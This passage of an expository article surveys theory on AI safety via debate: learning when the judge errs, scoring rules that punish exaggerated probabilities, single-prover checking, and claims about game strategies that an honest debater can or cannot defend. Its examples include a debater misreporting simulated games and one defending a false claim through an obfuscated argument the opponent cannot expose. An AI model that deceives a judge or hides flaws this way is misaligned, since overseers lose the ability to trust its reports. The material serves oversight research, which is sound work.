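This requirement excludes some correct arguments, such as a long mathematical proof in which every step has to be right. Li and colleagues consider the requirement natural when people's judgements are uncertain, because nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on hundreds of such judgements all being correct. A debater could supply a computer-checked proof for the mathematical parts. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is either small enough or robust enough to check in this way. How useful debate is in practice depends heavily on which important questions have robust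 arguments.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The original theorem assumes that both debaters know how the judge decides. In the model that Lechner and colleagues study, the debaters have to learn this from experience. In each round, one debater proposes an answer to a new question, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never find out whether the proposed answer was correct.

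Let $d$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any fixed learning method can guarantee not to exceed if the judge always follows its rule. If the judge breaks the rule in $k$ rounds, in some cases every method gives on the order of $kd$ wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues also describe a randomised method that gives at most $16kd$ wrong answers on average whenever $d$ is finite. Intuitively, each bad verdict can send the debaters back to the beginning, after which they may give up to $d$ more wrong answers.

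In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the effects of wrong labels and problem difficulty mostly add instead of multiplying. With $k$ wrong labels, the learner makes at most about $k + \sqrt{kL} + L$ mistakes, where $L$ measures the difficulty of the problem. If $k = 100$ and both $d$ and $L$ are 20, ignoring constant factors gives about 165 mistakes in ordinary learning and 2,000 in debate. A judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could therefore leave the debaters with a much higher error rate, however long they train.

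How the debaters earn their rewards also affects what they learn. In one example, the debate is about a single yes-or-no question, and the first debater has two arguments to choose from. One is decisive, so the judge gives the correct answer whatever the second debater says. The other is weak, and the judge then accepts the second debater's answer. If the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time when choices are random, the second debater can win by disagreeing.

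But suppose researchers assess the second debater by how many rounds it might lose in the worst case. It loses every round, whatever it does, against a first debater who always gives the right answer and the decisive argument. Always agreeing is therefore as good as any other strategy by this standard, and the pair may go on giving the wrong answer forever. Lechner and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the second debater's results with the best it could have achieved. The expected number of wrong answers in the example is then at most 1.5.

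Even with this correction, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperative ones. In another example, opposed debaters are wrong in up to half of all rounds, while cooperative debaters make at most one mistake. But the cooperative model assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, and debate is supposed to work even when one of them doesn't.

### Questions without a definite answer

The theorems apply to questions whose answers follow from fixed rules. It is much less clear what would settle whether a new policy will do more good than harm, because the answer depends on what people count as good and on a future that nobody can simulate in detail.

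Even a precise question can fall outside a theorem if its answer is too uncertain. The doubly-efficient protocol, as Holland and colleagues restate it, covers computations that output "yes" more than two thirds of the time or less than one third of the time. If careful reviewers following the same instructions would split evenly on whether caffeine helps students learn, the theorem doesn't determine who should win.

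Barnes and Christiano had their debaters argue about which of two answers was better, because people could not always agree on whether a claim was true. They also changed how debaters earned points for probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and one debater reports this honestly while the other claims 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time.

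A logarithmic scoring rule corrects this, because debaters then do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. The exaggerator gains $\ln(0.9999/0.98) \approx 0.02$ when the event happens and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.3$ when it doesn't, for an average loss of about 0.09.

Questions about games often satisfy this premise better than questions about policy do. Once everyone agrees on the rules, a guard's plan either guarantees at least 40% or it doesn't. But "Is this bluff a good move?" has no definite answer until someone specifies both players' strategies.

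### Judging without a second debater

Every form of debate relies on the honest side being able to win. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that the two systems may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. It instead proposes using the single-prover system described earlier for results that would stay the same if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers were wrong.

In one version, the prover commits to a full list of questions and answers by sending a short digest, which makes later changes detectable. The prover then gives a short proof that this list leads to the claimed result. The judge picks random entries and asks people whether the answers are correct. It needs to check a number of entries proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of the list's length.

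A prover with enough computing power could break the cryptography and cheat. So limits on computing power protect the judge here, although they also make it harder for an honest debater to expose an obfuscated argument. The version for black boxes that are low-degree polynomials does not require robustness, and the judge needs to query the black box only once. This version might suit a database encoded in the right form, but there is no reason to think that human judgement has this structure.

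Li and colleagues point out that a robust computation, one that can tolerate errors in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, has a sensitivity $\rho$ of at most about $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if it can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, $\rho$ is at most about 100. Removing the second debater therefore avoids relying on an honest opponent, but the argument still has to be robust in the case that best fits human judgement.

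### Claims about strategies that an efficient debater can defend

Whether an honest debater can defend a claim about a strategy in a game with hidden information depends on the evidence the claim needs. The table assumes that each debater is limited to time polynomial in the size of the input.

| Claim | Evidence the honest debater needs | Can an efficient debater defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| This short, fast program earns about $m$ against that one | Simulated games | Yes |
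| This strategy guarantees $m$ against one opponent with perfect recall, on an explicit game tree | A complete best-response calculation | Yes |
| This program fails to guarantee $m$ in a succinct game | A successful attack | Yes, if the debater has found one that is a short, fast program and wins by a clear margin |
| This program guarantees $m$ in a succinct game | A reason why no attack does better | Not in general, unless P = PSPACE |
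| No strategy guarantees $m$ in a succinct game in which both players hide information | A reason that covers every strategy | Not in general, because P differs from EXP |

Simulated games provide robust evidence if the result is far from the required success rate, but claims close to that rate are much harder to defend. Suppose Alice reports that a guard's plan stopped a particular attacker in 2,000 of 3,000 simulated break-ins, using random numbers that neither debater controlled. If the plan has to succeed more than half the time, her conclusion is false only if she misreported at least 500 games, and Bob then has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one by checking a random reported success. If the plan has to succeed at least 66% of the time, or in 1,980 games, 21 misreported games are enough to make the conclusion false, and his chance can fall to about 1 in 95.

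When the game tree is written out in full, Alice can write down the backward pass that finds a best response, and Bob can point to any mistake. The work is close to linear in the size of the tree, but in limit hold'em the transcript would need trillions of entries, even after merging equivalent positions. The debaters could also use the linear program to find an optimal randomised strategy for each side efficiently. The payoff that each strategy guarantees proves that the other side can't guarantee itself more than its own strategy does.

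In a succinct game, it can be much easier to show that a strategy is bad than that it is good. If Bob has found an attack that a short program can carry out, he can present it and let the judge simulate some games. Local best response tests poker programs in much the same way.

To show that a plan is safe, Alice has to rule out every attack. Suppose the attacker has two possible moves on each turn and then makes one of two possible observations. Alice claims a limit on the attacker's total success and supports it with four smaller limits, one for each combination of move and observation. All four must hold, so the sensitivity is 4. If the attacker has five turns, Bob can find a false limit by choosing at random with probability at least 1/1,024, so a few thousand debates would be enough to find one.

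With 20 turns, Bob's guaranteed chance is $4^{-20}$, or about one in a trillion. There are $4^{20}$ complete records of the attacker's moves and observations, so random debate is no better than checking them one by one. An honest Alice faces a similar difficulty, because she has to work out correct limits. Some games have enough structure for a short argument. For example, the guard who tosses a coin each night stops half of all attacks because the attacker can't predict the coin, however many nights the attacker has watched.

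Claims about teams can hide a flaw, as the claim that RSA-2048 is prime does, even when Bob can cross-examine. Let $N$ be RSA-2048, and take a graph with four vertices for each number $u$ from 2 to $N-1$. The four vertices are all joined to one another if $u$ divides $N$, and have no edges otherwise. A small circuit can check with one division whether two vertices are joined. Since $N$ is not prime, some group of four is fully joined, so the graph has no proper 3-colouring.

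Alice says that the graph has a valid three-colouring, and her copies always colour the four vertices in a group red, green, blue and red. Bob knows from a primality test that she is wrong, and he can predict exactly how her copies will answer. But to win he has to name two joined vertices with the same colour, which would require finding a factor of RSA-2048.
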